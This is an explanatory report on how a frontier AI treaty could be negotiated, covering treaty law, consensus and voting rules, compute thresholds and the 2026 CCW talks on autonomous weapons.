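# Decision rules and negotiating mandates for a frontier AI agreement

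## How an international agreement is made and where a state can say no

An international agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty setting common rules for the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their development. No such treaty exists. Researchers have written several drafts, some in full treaty language, but a draft becomes law only if governments take it through several steps, and at most of them some government can block it or withdraw. Which governments can do so depends on what they decide before discussing the substance: who takes part, what task the negotiators are given, and how much agreement is required.

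### What the states would be negotiating

Most proposals begin with training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They recommend a threshold above which developers must submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of government AI safety institutes could then pause any project whose risks it judged unacceptable.

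Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. Inspection would have to be demanding because the parties would have strong reasons to suspect each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which takes a deal between the United States and China as its model case, suggests that a secret training run should take a violator more than a hundred times as long as an open one.

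A milder agreement might contain only shared safety standards and a duty to report serious incidents. The difference matters for procedure because a state that stays out of an incident-reporting scheme deprives the others of some information, while a capable state that stays out of a training cap may build the system the cap is meant to prevent.

As of early December 2026, no forum appears to have a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on frontier AI, whether mild or strict. The first binding international treaty on AI, completed by the Council of Europe in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Otherwise, governments have mostly produced declarations and principles without legal force, known as soft law. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that states have kept the decisive say over agendas and texts even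 where companies and civil society groups participate.

States already have several places to discuss AI. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, describes a UN scientific panel of 40 experts, whose term began in February 2026, and a Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 signatory countries. The UN also has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the United States and China hold their own dialogue. Autonomous weapons were the AI question on the agenda of the 2026 conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) asks in its subtitle what the UN should do with that forum.

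On 25 November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft concerns the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI and support for the panel and the dialogue. Nothing in the article points to treaty negotiations.

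### From mandate to adopted text

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the ground rules for making treaties. Many are defaults that apply only where the states concerned have not agreed otherwise. The United States and India are not parties to the convention, but both treat parts of it as binding customary law, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

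A negotiation begins with a mandate, the decision that sets its task, scope, participants and deadline, and often its decision rule (how much agreement a text will need). The history of the Vienna Convention shows how long the process can take. The General Assembly called the conference by resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and again in 1969, working from 75 draft articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They adopted the text on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. On the same timetable, a frontier AI treaty with a mandate in 2027 would bind its first parties in 2040. States are not legally required to take this long, but they have to plan for the possibility.

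Once delegates convene, they adopt rules of procedure. Most of these are routine. The exception is the decision rule, which states fight over at this stage if the mandate has left it open.

Article 9 of the Vienna Convention sets two default rules for adopting a treaty's text. Ordinarily, every state that took part in drawing up the text must consent. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The convention does not define an international conference, but lawyers usually take the two-thirds rule to cover large gatherings and the unanimity rule to cover talks among a few states. So, absent any other arrangement, five AI powers negotiating among themselves would each hold a veto, but none of them would hold one at a conference with 150 other states. A two-thirds majority can also decide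 to work by consensus, which gives up its ability to outvote anyone.

Consensus means adopting a proposal without a vote when no participating state formally objects. InforMEA, an information portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as a spoken or written statement by which a delegation informs the meeting that it objects to the adoption of a proposal. A text can therefore still be adopted if a government that dislikes it stays silent or puts its doubts on the record without formally objecting.

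Unanimity is stricter because every state has to say yes, and in its strictest form a single abstention defeats the text. A vote is decided by the number of states for and against, and in UN practice abstentions aren't counted. Many negotiations have a voting fallback, which means delegates must first try for consensus, but a set majority can adopt the text if they fail.

States can disagree about what consensus means. The final UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, in March 2013, had to adopt its text by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts how delegates then argued over whether three states could block the treaty. The conference closed without adopting it. A few days later, supporters took the treaty to the General Assembly, where states can vote, and it passed by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions.

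A margin that is enough in one forum may fail in another. The AI resolution of November 2026 passed with 79 of the 136 votes cast because committees of the General Assembly decide by simple majority. Under the two-thirds default for treaty conferences, it would have needed 91.

The negotiation itself has few legal rules. A delegate needs "full powers", a document of authority from the government, unless the delegate's office already confers that authority, as a foreign minister's does. Drafting and bargaining end with adoption, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines as the formal act that establishes the form and content of a treaty. Adoption does not commit any state to the treaty's obligations, even a state that voted in favour. Only the preliminary clauses, such as those on how the treaty will enter into force, apply from that day.

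### From adopted text to binding law

An agreement may open for signature long after it is adopted. The General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents on 15 December 2025, and according to the United Nations notice, it was due to open for signature in the second half of 2026.

For most multilateral treaties, a signature only expresses an intention to join, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that signed a training cap and then launched a training run far above it would arguably breach that duty, though it could have freed itself beforehand by announcing that it would not join.

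A signatory becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal instrument with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. Approval by a national parliament is not enough without that deposit. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a government can take credit for signing a treaty and never ratify it.

Entry into force is the moment at which the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Under Article 24 this happens as the treaty provides or, if the treaty is silent, once every negotiating state has consented. Drafters now always write a clause of their own in treaties that the Secretary-General keeps, and the *Treaty Handbook* has examples of how much the clauses differ:

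- The 1967 refugee protocol needed six accessions.
- The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications or their equivalent, from any states at all.
- One route to force for the 2006 tropical timber agreement required 12 producer governments with at least 60 per cent of the votes set out in its annex, and 10 consumer governments with 60 per cent of world imports.
- The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by every state on a list in its annex.

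The timber formula may be the most suggestive for AI, since negotiators could write a similar clause around shares of computing capacity.

A state can join a treaty that others have already negotiated by acceding to it. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification and takes a single step. Under Article 15, a state may accede only if the treaty allows it, the negotiating states agreed to it, or all the parties agree to it afterwards. A small group of founders can therefore exclude other states. An acceding state accepts the text as it stands, apart from any permissible reservation, which is a statement by which a state excludes or modifies certain provisions for itself. If only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the condition that all apply the whole of it, a reservation needs every party's acceptance under Article 20. This rule would probably apply to a training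 cap between rivals.

Amendment rules matter for an AI agreement because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires, making a fixed threshold less effective. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have the parties revisit the threshold at least once a year, and other work on compute thresholds suggests revising it every couple of months. Under the default in Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, so a state could stay in the treaty and legally keep the old, looser threshold. To avoid this, drafters have to write a different procedure into the treaty at the start. Scher and colleagues would give decisions to an executive council with the United States and China as its initial members, reasoning that an agreement adapts fastest when few parties have to approve a change.

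Withdrawal is the last stage at which a state can say no. A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on leaving, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

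Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues for an explicit right to leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A party that saw an outsider start building one would want to be free of the agreement before it was finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. It also means that parties can rely on each other's promises for only four months ahead, which they would have to weigh when deciding how much to give up.

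None of these stages can bind a state that has not consented. Under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent, and under Article 35 the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The convention allows a treaty rule to become binding on outsiders as customary law, but custom develops from wide and settled practice, so nobody could count on it for a new technology. The parties can still put pressure on an outsider, and Scher and colleagues' plan includes sanctions and export controls for this purpose.

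### Three ways to refuse

A holdout is a state that refuses an agreement most others want. It can block the start of talks, block agreement on the text, or decline to join the finished treaty, and the other states lose something different in each case.

To block negotiations at the start, a state denies the negotiators a mandate. It loses little by doing this. There is no text yet, so it doesn't have to name the provision it cannot accept, and it can keep attending discussions that have no authority to produce anything. Weakening the mandate so that delegates may "consider" an issue but not negotiate on it has much the same effect.

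A state that blocks the text does so in public, after the others have spent months or years negotiating it. But by then the text exists, and its supporters can take it to another forum, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

A state can stay outside a treaty without objecting to it. It can decline to sign, or sign and never ratify, and the treaty goes ahead among the others with whatever value it has without that state.

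The procedure determines how many of these refusals a single state can make. The table sets out four procedures that governments could use for frontier AI.

| Procedure | Can one state block the start of talks? | Can one state block the text? | Can it stay outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum that works by consensus | Yes, any participant | Yes, any participant | Yes |
| A UN mandate that allows a vote | No, it needs enough allies to defeat the mandate | No, under a two-thirds rule it needs more than a third of the votes cast | Yes |
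| A start among the leading AI powers | Yes, if the talks depend on it; no, if it is not in the group | Yes, if it is in the group; otherwise no | Yes |
| A treaty among willing states that others can join | No, the willing begin without it | Not from outside; a participant can if the group works by consensus | Yes |

The last column is the same for every procedure because, under Article 34, a government that dislikes the result can still decline to join. A state can lose its power to block the text under a voting rule, or to block the start if a coalition of the willing goes ahead without it.

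A treaty's entry-into-force clause can turn a refusal to join into a veto. Any state on the test-ban treaty's list can keep that treaty from binding anyone by not ratifying it, and thirty years after its adoption the treaty is still not in force. If the drafters of an AI treaty forgot to replace the default in Article 24, any state that helped negotiate the text, including one that had lost the vote on it, could keep the treaty from taking effect for all the others.

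## The case for a forum that works by consensus

A strict limit on frontier AI achieves little unless the states that build frontier AI accept it, and those states have the most to lose if others can outvote them. Consensus removes that risk. A government with a veto can send its experts, propose language and let the talks run for years, because the others can adopt nothing over its objection. Supporters of consensus also argue that states are more likely to carry out a text they accepted than one a majority pressed on them, and that no government has to live with rules about its own security that other governments imposed.

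States have argued over these claims mostly in talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the CCW, a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols that contain the rules on particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and decides by consensus.

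### Why states defend the veto

In 2024 the United States told the UN Secretary-General that the expert group was uniquely suitable because it was an "inclusive, consensus forum". It warned that efforts that excluded interested states or proceeded without consensus might lead to fragmentation, and added that delegations routinely included people with military, technical and legal experience. With six allies, it had also proposed draft articles that would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, or to carry out attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. The most practical argument for consensus on frontier AI may be that officials who understand the systems, and who would later have to apply the rules, are more likely to bring proposals if their government cannot be outvoted.

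In its own submission that year, Russia valued the group for balancing humanitarian concerns with states' legitimate defence interests, and called moving the subject to any other forum counterproductive. When Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on the weapons in November 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) argued that the group already brought together all the key states researching and using the technology. Russia also opposed parallel talks, "artificial deadlines" and any attempt to prejudge the outcome.

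Both governments benefit from a veto, so their praise for it is weak evidence that they would stay away without one. Other states have different reasons for liking the forum. The Netherlands, whose diplomat Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group, stressed in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the CCW's parties, unlike those of some other weapons treaties, include all the major military powers. Japan similarly argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if states with advanced technology took part and agreed to them. An editorial passage in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the CCW's latest conference, ties this position to Japan's national interest, since a protocol without North Korea, Russia and China would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons.

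None of these governments offered evidence that states comply better with texts adopted by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best example available to them. The Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, completed that text in 1992, and the United States and Russia have both since destroyed the stockpiles they declared. But Washington and Moscow had signed a deal in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, so the treaty may have recorded a decision they had already made. States that do not intend to comply can block a consensus text, and that alone will tend to give the texts that are adopted good compliance records.

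The claim about security also needs qualifying, because an outvoted government can still stay out of the treaty and keep its legal freedom. But it loses control over the text by which other governments, its own public and perhaps its allies will judge it. Russia and the United States presumably think this matters, since they would otherwise have little reason to resist the negotiation of a treaty they could decline to join.

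### Three years of work on "elements"

In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to agree, again by consensus, on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) that the last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. States that wanted a treaty and states that did not could therefore both accept the task.

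The chair produced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. Much of the argument was about scope. Most states wanted to delete the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons, since a weapon can injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it and pointed out that it was in the group's title and mandate. Delegates had accepted the word to get the talks going, and these four states were now using it to argue for a narrower scope.

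Support for moving to negotiations still grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. Bruun and colleagues also found that most states still thought the CCW the most suitable forum, though some valued the General Assembly because every state has a mission in New York and decisions there do not need consensus.

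The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements call on states to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and to be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They also call for measures against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too much. Defenders of consensus can fairly call this an achievement, since neither Russia nor the United States objected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was less impressed, noting that the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. A ban on weapons whose behaviour the user cannot predict had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

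In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair presented a draft of the report recommending that the coming Review Conference decide on the group's future work by consensus. This procedural recommendation drew less attention. Because every member of the group has a veto, the group was unlikely to recommend any other rule.

### A conference that never adopted its agenda

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with three rival plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a binding protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft in time for that year's annual meeting. A second proposal, which drew more support, allowed until 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year.

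The United States proposed a five-year, non-binding process. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarised, it argued that states could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also held that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. The experts would write a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

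Discussion of these plans ran into a dispute over who could speak. The CCW has long let observers such as the European Union (EU), the ICRC and campaign groups speak. The day before the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes the disruption that followed on the opening day. The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the ordinary business of a Review Conference.

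They had warning as early as the annual meeting of November 2024. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, and the parties ended up meeting informally. Only a week earlier, in its General Assembly statement, Russia had defended the expert group, a separate body attended by the same states, as inclusive and open to all interested parties. A working paper of November 2025, issued only in Russian (United Nations, 2025), proposed that each non-state participant speak once, informally, and after the states had finished with every substantive item. That month's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

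These episodes matter for the design of any AI forum because they show that a state can use consensus to block procedure, and people usually defend consensus as a protection against unwelcome rules on substance. In the CCW, consensus also covers the agenda, the speakers' list and the confirmation of the rules of procedure. A state can use up a five-day conference on these without having to say anything about the weapons.

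### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Delegates did discuss the mandate, mostly behind closed doors. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for a newsletter of Lex International, which favours a treaty. The table follows the wording Løvold reported.

| Time | Task proposed for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
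| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
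| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each change was a concession. The CCW makes binding law through protocols, whereas an instrument may be a political declaration. "Consider and formulate" came from the 2023 mandate and would have repeated it. Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, given that the CCW is already a framework for protocols. By two in the morning the text no longer provided for a treaty, and Russia still reportedly refused both the verb "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. This was consistent with Russia's written statements to the other parties since at least 2024, when it said it was willing to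 continue on the basis of a "discussion mandate" and consensus (Russian Federation, 2024).

The conference adopted the last version shortly before dawn. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the official final document, the experts must draw up an instrument setting out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, and the 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027. The group's report is due in 2028, and the group must adopt it by consensus, including the recommendation on legal force.

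The official document does not identify the objectors or their reasons, so the evidence on who blocked the stronger mandate comes from press and campaigners' accounts. These agree that Russia did. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, name only Russia. Løvold also blames the United States, and a Swissinfo report lists it among the states that opposed a specific mandate. The American working paper leaves little doubt about the country's preference, but the accounts of the final hours describe Russian objections, and the United States may not have had to use its own veto.

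The majority on the other side was large. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the count at 98 midway through the conference. The group campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in reporting a high number, but Swissinfo also reported nearly 100. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up 77 per cent of its members.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty, called the result an "empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but saw a strong signal in the number of states that had backed negotiations. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, was much more positive. Its foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release that Ziegler (2026) reprinted beside the Swissinfo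 report in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The Swiss have a point, because the experts spent the previous three years on elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument. But the step is small, because any party can block the recommendation in 2028 and then the adoption of a protocol, having given up nothing in the meantime. The draft may be most useful in another forum, as the draft of the Arms Trade Treaty was.

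### Underdal's law

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this pattern in 1980, in a study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious programme" holds that collective action will go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. It depends on two stated premises and one that Underdal's wording leaves implicit:

1. States can establish the measure only if all the significant parties agree to it.
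2. They judge the measure on its own merits and do not trade it against anything else.
3. They differ in how strict a measure they would accept, and each prefers no agreement to one beyond its limit.

Suppose five states are negotiating a cap on training compute, and the lowest caps they would accept are 10^23, 10^24, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Under consensus, the strictest cap they can adopt is 10^26, because the fifth state would object to anything lower, however much the other four wanted it. Under a two-thirds rule, four votes would be enough to adopt a cap of 10^25, but the fifth state would probably refuse to join. A defender of consensus can reasonably prefer the looser cap if the fifth state is the one most likely to exceed it.

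Underdal's first premise is about significant parties, but a consensus rule gives every other party the same power. In a forum of 128 states, a state with no AI industry and no prospect of developing one can limit the text to what it will accept. It might do so because of an unrelated quarrel or as a favour to an ally.

The night of 20 November fits the law fairly well, though not exactly. The text moved towards Russia's position until Russia stopped objecting. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, but the United States had asked for a non-binding document and a final report in 2031. The adopted mandate keeps a binding protocol possible and sets the majority's date of 2028. The concession on the date was small, however, because the report needs consensus, so any party can make it miss the deadline.

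Negotiators can get round the law by removing one of its premises. Side payments compensate a reluctant state for agreeing. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. A package deal trades concessions on different issues instead of money. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, coastal states obtained 200-mile economic zones and the naval powers obtained passage through straits, and neither side would have accepted the other's demand alone. Differentiated duties drop the assumption that every state must accept the same level of obligation at the same time. The CCW itself did this in its 1996 protocol on landmines, which let states postpone some technical requirements for up to nine years.

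A package deal on frontier AI would most obviously include access to chips, computing capacity and the benefits of advanced models. For example, the United States might ease export controls in return for a Chinese commitment to a training cap. A forum can arrange such a trade only if its mandate covers both subjects, and the CCW's experts may discuss humanitarian law and autonomous weapons but not export controls or trade. Package deals also take shape during negotiations, when delegates have found out what each government wants most. Russia objected to starting negotiations, so the majority could offer only weaker wording, which it did at least five times in two days.

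Autonomous weapons may also be a harder subject than frontier AI because armies already use them in Ukraine, where Russia is fighting, and a government seldom gives up a weapon in the middle of a war. A government that feared losing control of its own most advanced AI system would have a selfish reason to accept a limit, so the least enthusiastic party would accept more without any payment. But frontier AI is harder in another respect, because an agreement could require Russia and the United States to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, which nobody in Geneva was asking them to do.

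### What a vote would have changed

Under a two-thirds rule, the 98 states would probably have won, since they would have needed 86 votes if every party had voted. The experts would have begun negotiating a protocol in March 2027, and the supporters might have had a finished text by 2028.

That text would not have bound Russia or the United States unless they joined it. As of May 2026, only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined even the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which 日本時事新聞 cites as a ban that came before the weapon's use. The conference is therefore good evidence that one state can stop a mandate that most others want, but it cannot show that consensus is why Russian and American autonomous weapons remain without new legal limits, since both governments could have lost the vote and carried on as before. The other states lost a treaty among themselves and whatever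 pressure it would have put on those outside.

The case for the veto has a similar gap. Russia attended, as the veto's defenders would predict, and then blocked the agenda and refused to negotiate. The CCW has never tried deciding by vote, so its record can't show whether Russia would have walked out of a conference that could outvote it or stayed to influence the text. In October 2026 Russia and the United States did take part in a General Assembly committee vote on the same weapons, which they lost by 163 to 5. But that resolution only urged the CCW's parties to negotiate, so they risked very little by taking part.

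## The case for a UN mandate that allows a vote

The majority that failed in Geneva could still take the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. Supporters of a UN mandate would start talks on frontier AI there. A majority could open the negotiations over any government's objection, and every state would have a seat. A state that expected to lose a vote would also have a reason to bargain instead of refusing.

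### How the Assembly opens negotiations

One or more governments draft a resolution and usually take it first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, where every member state has a seat. If a simple majority approves it there, the draft goes to the full Assembly (the plenary) for the decisive vote. The resolution can create a negotiating committee or call a separate conference, and set its task, meeting days, deadline and decision rule. The negotiators send the finished text back to the Assembly, which adopts it and opens it for signature.

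Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for "important questions" in the General Assembly's plenary, and a simple majority for everything else. The Charter's list of important questions includes recommendations on international peace and security but not technology, trade or development, and the Assembly can add to the list by simple majority. Sponsors of an AI mandate would have some reason to present it as a matter of technology or development, since opponents of a security mandate could argue that it needs two-thirds. If all 193 members voted, a state trying to defeat the mandate would need 96 allies under a simple majority rule and 64 under a two-thirds rule.

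The Assembly opened the talks on its cybercrime convention by simple majority in December 2019, over the objections of the United States and the European Union. According to CircleID's *U.N. Approves Resolution to Combat Cybercrime* (2019), 79 states voted for a text that Russia had drafted, 60 voted against and 33 abstained. Under a two-thirds rule, the sponsors would have needed 93 votes, and the talks would not have begun.

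A substantive decision by the 15-member Security Council needs nine votes in favour and fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. The Council's advantage is that only its resolutions bind states, as Computer Weekly noted in an article on the autonomous weapons votes. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, without any state having to ratify the order. In theory it could impose rules on frontier AI in the same way. It scheduled a discussion of AI and international security for 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But the United States and China could each veto any such rule, so the Council would still need the consent of the two governments whose consent is hardest to get.

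### Inside a fallback clause

A mandate that allows a vote usually requires delegates to seek consensus first. The cybercrime talks had a typical clause, in paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021). The negotiating committee had to follow the Assembly's rules of procedure and seek consensus on matters of substance. If it found none, two-thirds of the representatives present and voting could decide. Before any such vote, the Chair, "upon a decision of the Bureau", had to inform the committee that it had exhausted every effort to reach consensus.

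The Bureau, the group of officers who run the talks, had 15 members: an Algerian chair, an Indonesian rapporteur and 13 vice-chairs, including officials from China, Russia and the United States. The Chair could not end the search for consensus alone, and a delegation with enough support to win a vote could not simply demand one. The resolution does not specify how the Bureau makes decisions. If its members insisted on unanimity, a state on the Bureau that expected to lose the vote could block it, so it would be wise for an AI mandate to specify that the Bureau decides by majority.

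Counting only those "present and voting" also lowers the number of votes needed. Suppose 150 delegations attend the last session on an AI treaty and 30 abstain. Eighty of the remaining 120 can adopt the text, although they are fewer than half of the UN's members, and it takes 41 votes to block it.

The two-thirds requirement covered only matters of substance. The Assembly's rules let a simple majority decide procedure, so no single state could have held up the agenda as Russia did in Geneva. A single state also could not exclude observers. The Russian draft of the resolution would have let any one government keep a campaign group or a company out of the talks, a power the British delegate called a veto. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* records that the Assembly replaced that paragraph by 82 votes to 33, with 43 abstentions.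 Governments could still object to a group on the list, but the whole committee made the final decision.

Brazil proposed the two-thirds clause, also as an amendment to the Russian draft, and it passed by 88 to 42 with 32 abstentions. The original draft had relied on the Assembly's ordinary rules, under which a committee decides by simple majority. Switzerland's delegate described two-thirds as the best compromise between states that wanted consensus and states that wanted a simple majority. The EU said the clause would prevent one or two states from blocking, and the United States thought it could build confidence on the way to a fuller consensus. Both probably also wanted a higher threshold because the 60 states that had opposed the talks in 2019 had cast 43 per cent of the votes, enough to block a text under a two-thirds rule but not under a simple majority.

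Russia's delegate told the Assembly that under its rules "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus". Global Initiative, an organised-crime research group, reported that Russia had wanted to hold the talks under the Assembly mainly so that a majority could decide them. Yet Russia insists on consensus in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. It had a majority on cybercrime and is in a small minority on autonomous weapons, so the simplest explanation is that it prefers whichever rule suits its likely share of the vote. US support for the two-thirds clause fits the same explanation.

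### Why a state that can lose a vote may bargain

In the earlier example of five states negotiating a cap on training compute, the fifth would accept nothing stricter than 10^26 FLOP. It can block a treaty under consensus, but a two-thirds rule would let the other four adopt a stricter cap without it. It would then have to compare a compromise with a text the other four wrote alone, rather than with no treaty.

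Suppose the fifth state values having no treaty at 0 and a compromise, say the stricter cap with a three-year delay, at −1. If lost trade and strained alliances would put staying outside the others' treaty at −2, it should accept the compromise. If staying outside is only −0.5, it should let the others vote and carry on as before. The majority will agree to the compromise only if it values a delayed cap that includes the fifth state more than an immediate cap that does not. A voting rule removes the option of no treaty, but how much the fifth state loses by staying outside depends on what the other states are willing to do to an outsider.

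Campaigners on autonomous weapons also argue from fairness. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly exploited the CCW's consensus rule to block treaty proposals. Stop Killer Robots wants states to meet under the General Assembly because every country has a stake in the outcome, and roughly a third of the UN's members are not parties to the CCW. This argument carries over to frontier AI fairly easily, since a country with no AI industry may still suffer cyberattacks or accidents involving systems built elsewhere. But it supports giving every state a seat, which a forum could do while still deciding by consensus.

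### Two treaties that passed through the Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after three states had used a consensus rule to block it. In 2006 the United States had cast the only vote against starting work on the treaty. It changed its position in 2009 on condition that the conference work by consensus, and in 2013 it voted for the treaty. Supporters of voting can cite that 2013 vote, but defenders of the veto can reply that the United States had agreed to negotiations on condition of consensus.

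The cybercrime convention is a better test because a vote was possible from the start. At the final session, in August 2024, Iran forced votes on removing several human rights safeguards and lost every vote, one of them by 102 to 23. The committee then approved the whole text by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December.

The objectors had stayed in the talks. The United States opposed them in 2019, but by May 2021 one of its officials was a vice-chair. Brazil had cited the high seas conference as a precedent for its two-thirds clause, and that conference also adopted its treaty without a vote, in 2023. Delegates who know a vote is coming seem to settle most of their differences before it.

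But the cybercrime case is weaker evidence than supporters might like of how a decisive state behaves when it is nearly alone. The objectors of 2019 had enough votes to block a text, so they could safely stay in the talks. A frontier AI power might have only a few allies. States that negotiate a treaty also may not join it, and the United States did not sign the cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The talks took five years from mandate to adoption, about a year longer than the Assembly had planned.

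### What the Assembly has decided on AI

The Assembly has held a series of votes on AI, and none of them has opened treaty negotiations.

| Date | Subject | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Consultations on autonomous weapons | 166 to 3 |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No vote |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 to 6 |
| Late 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 to 9 |
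| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117 to 2 |
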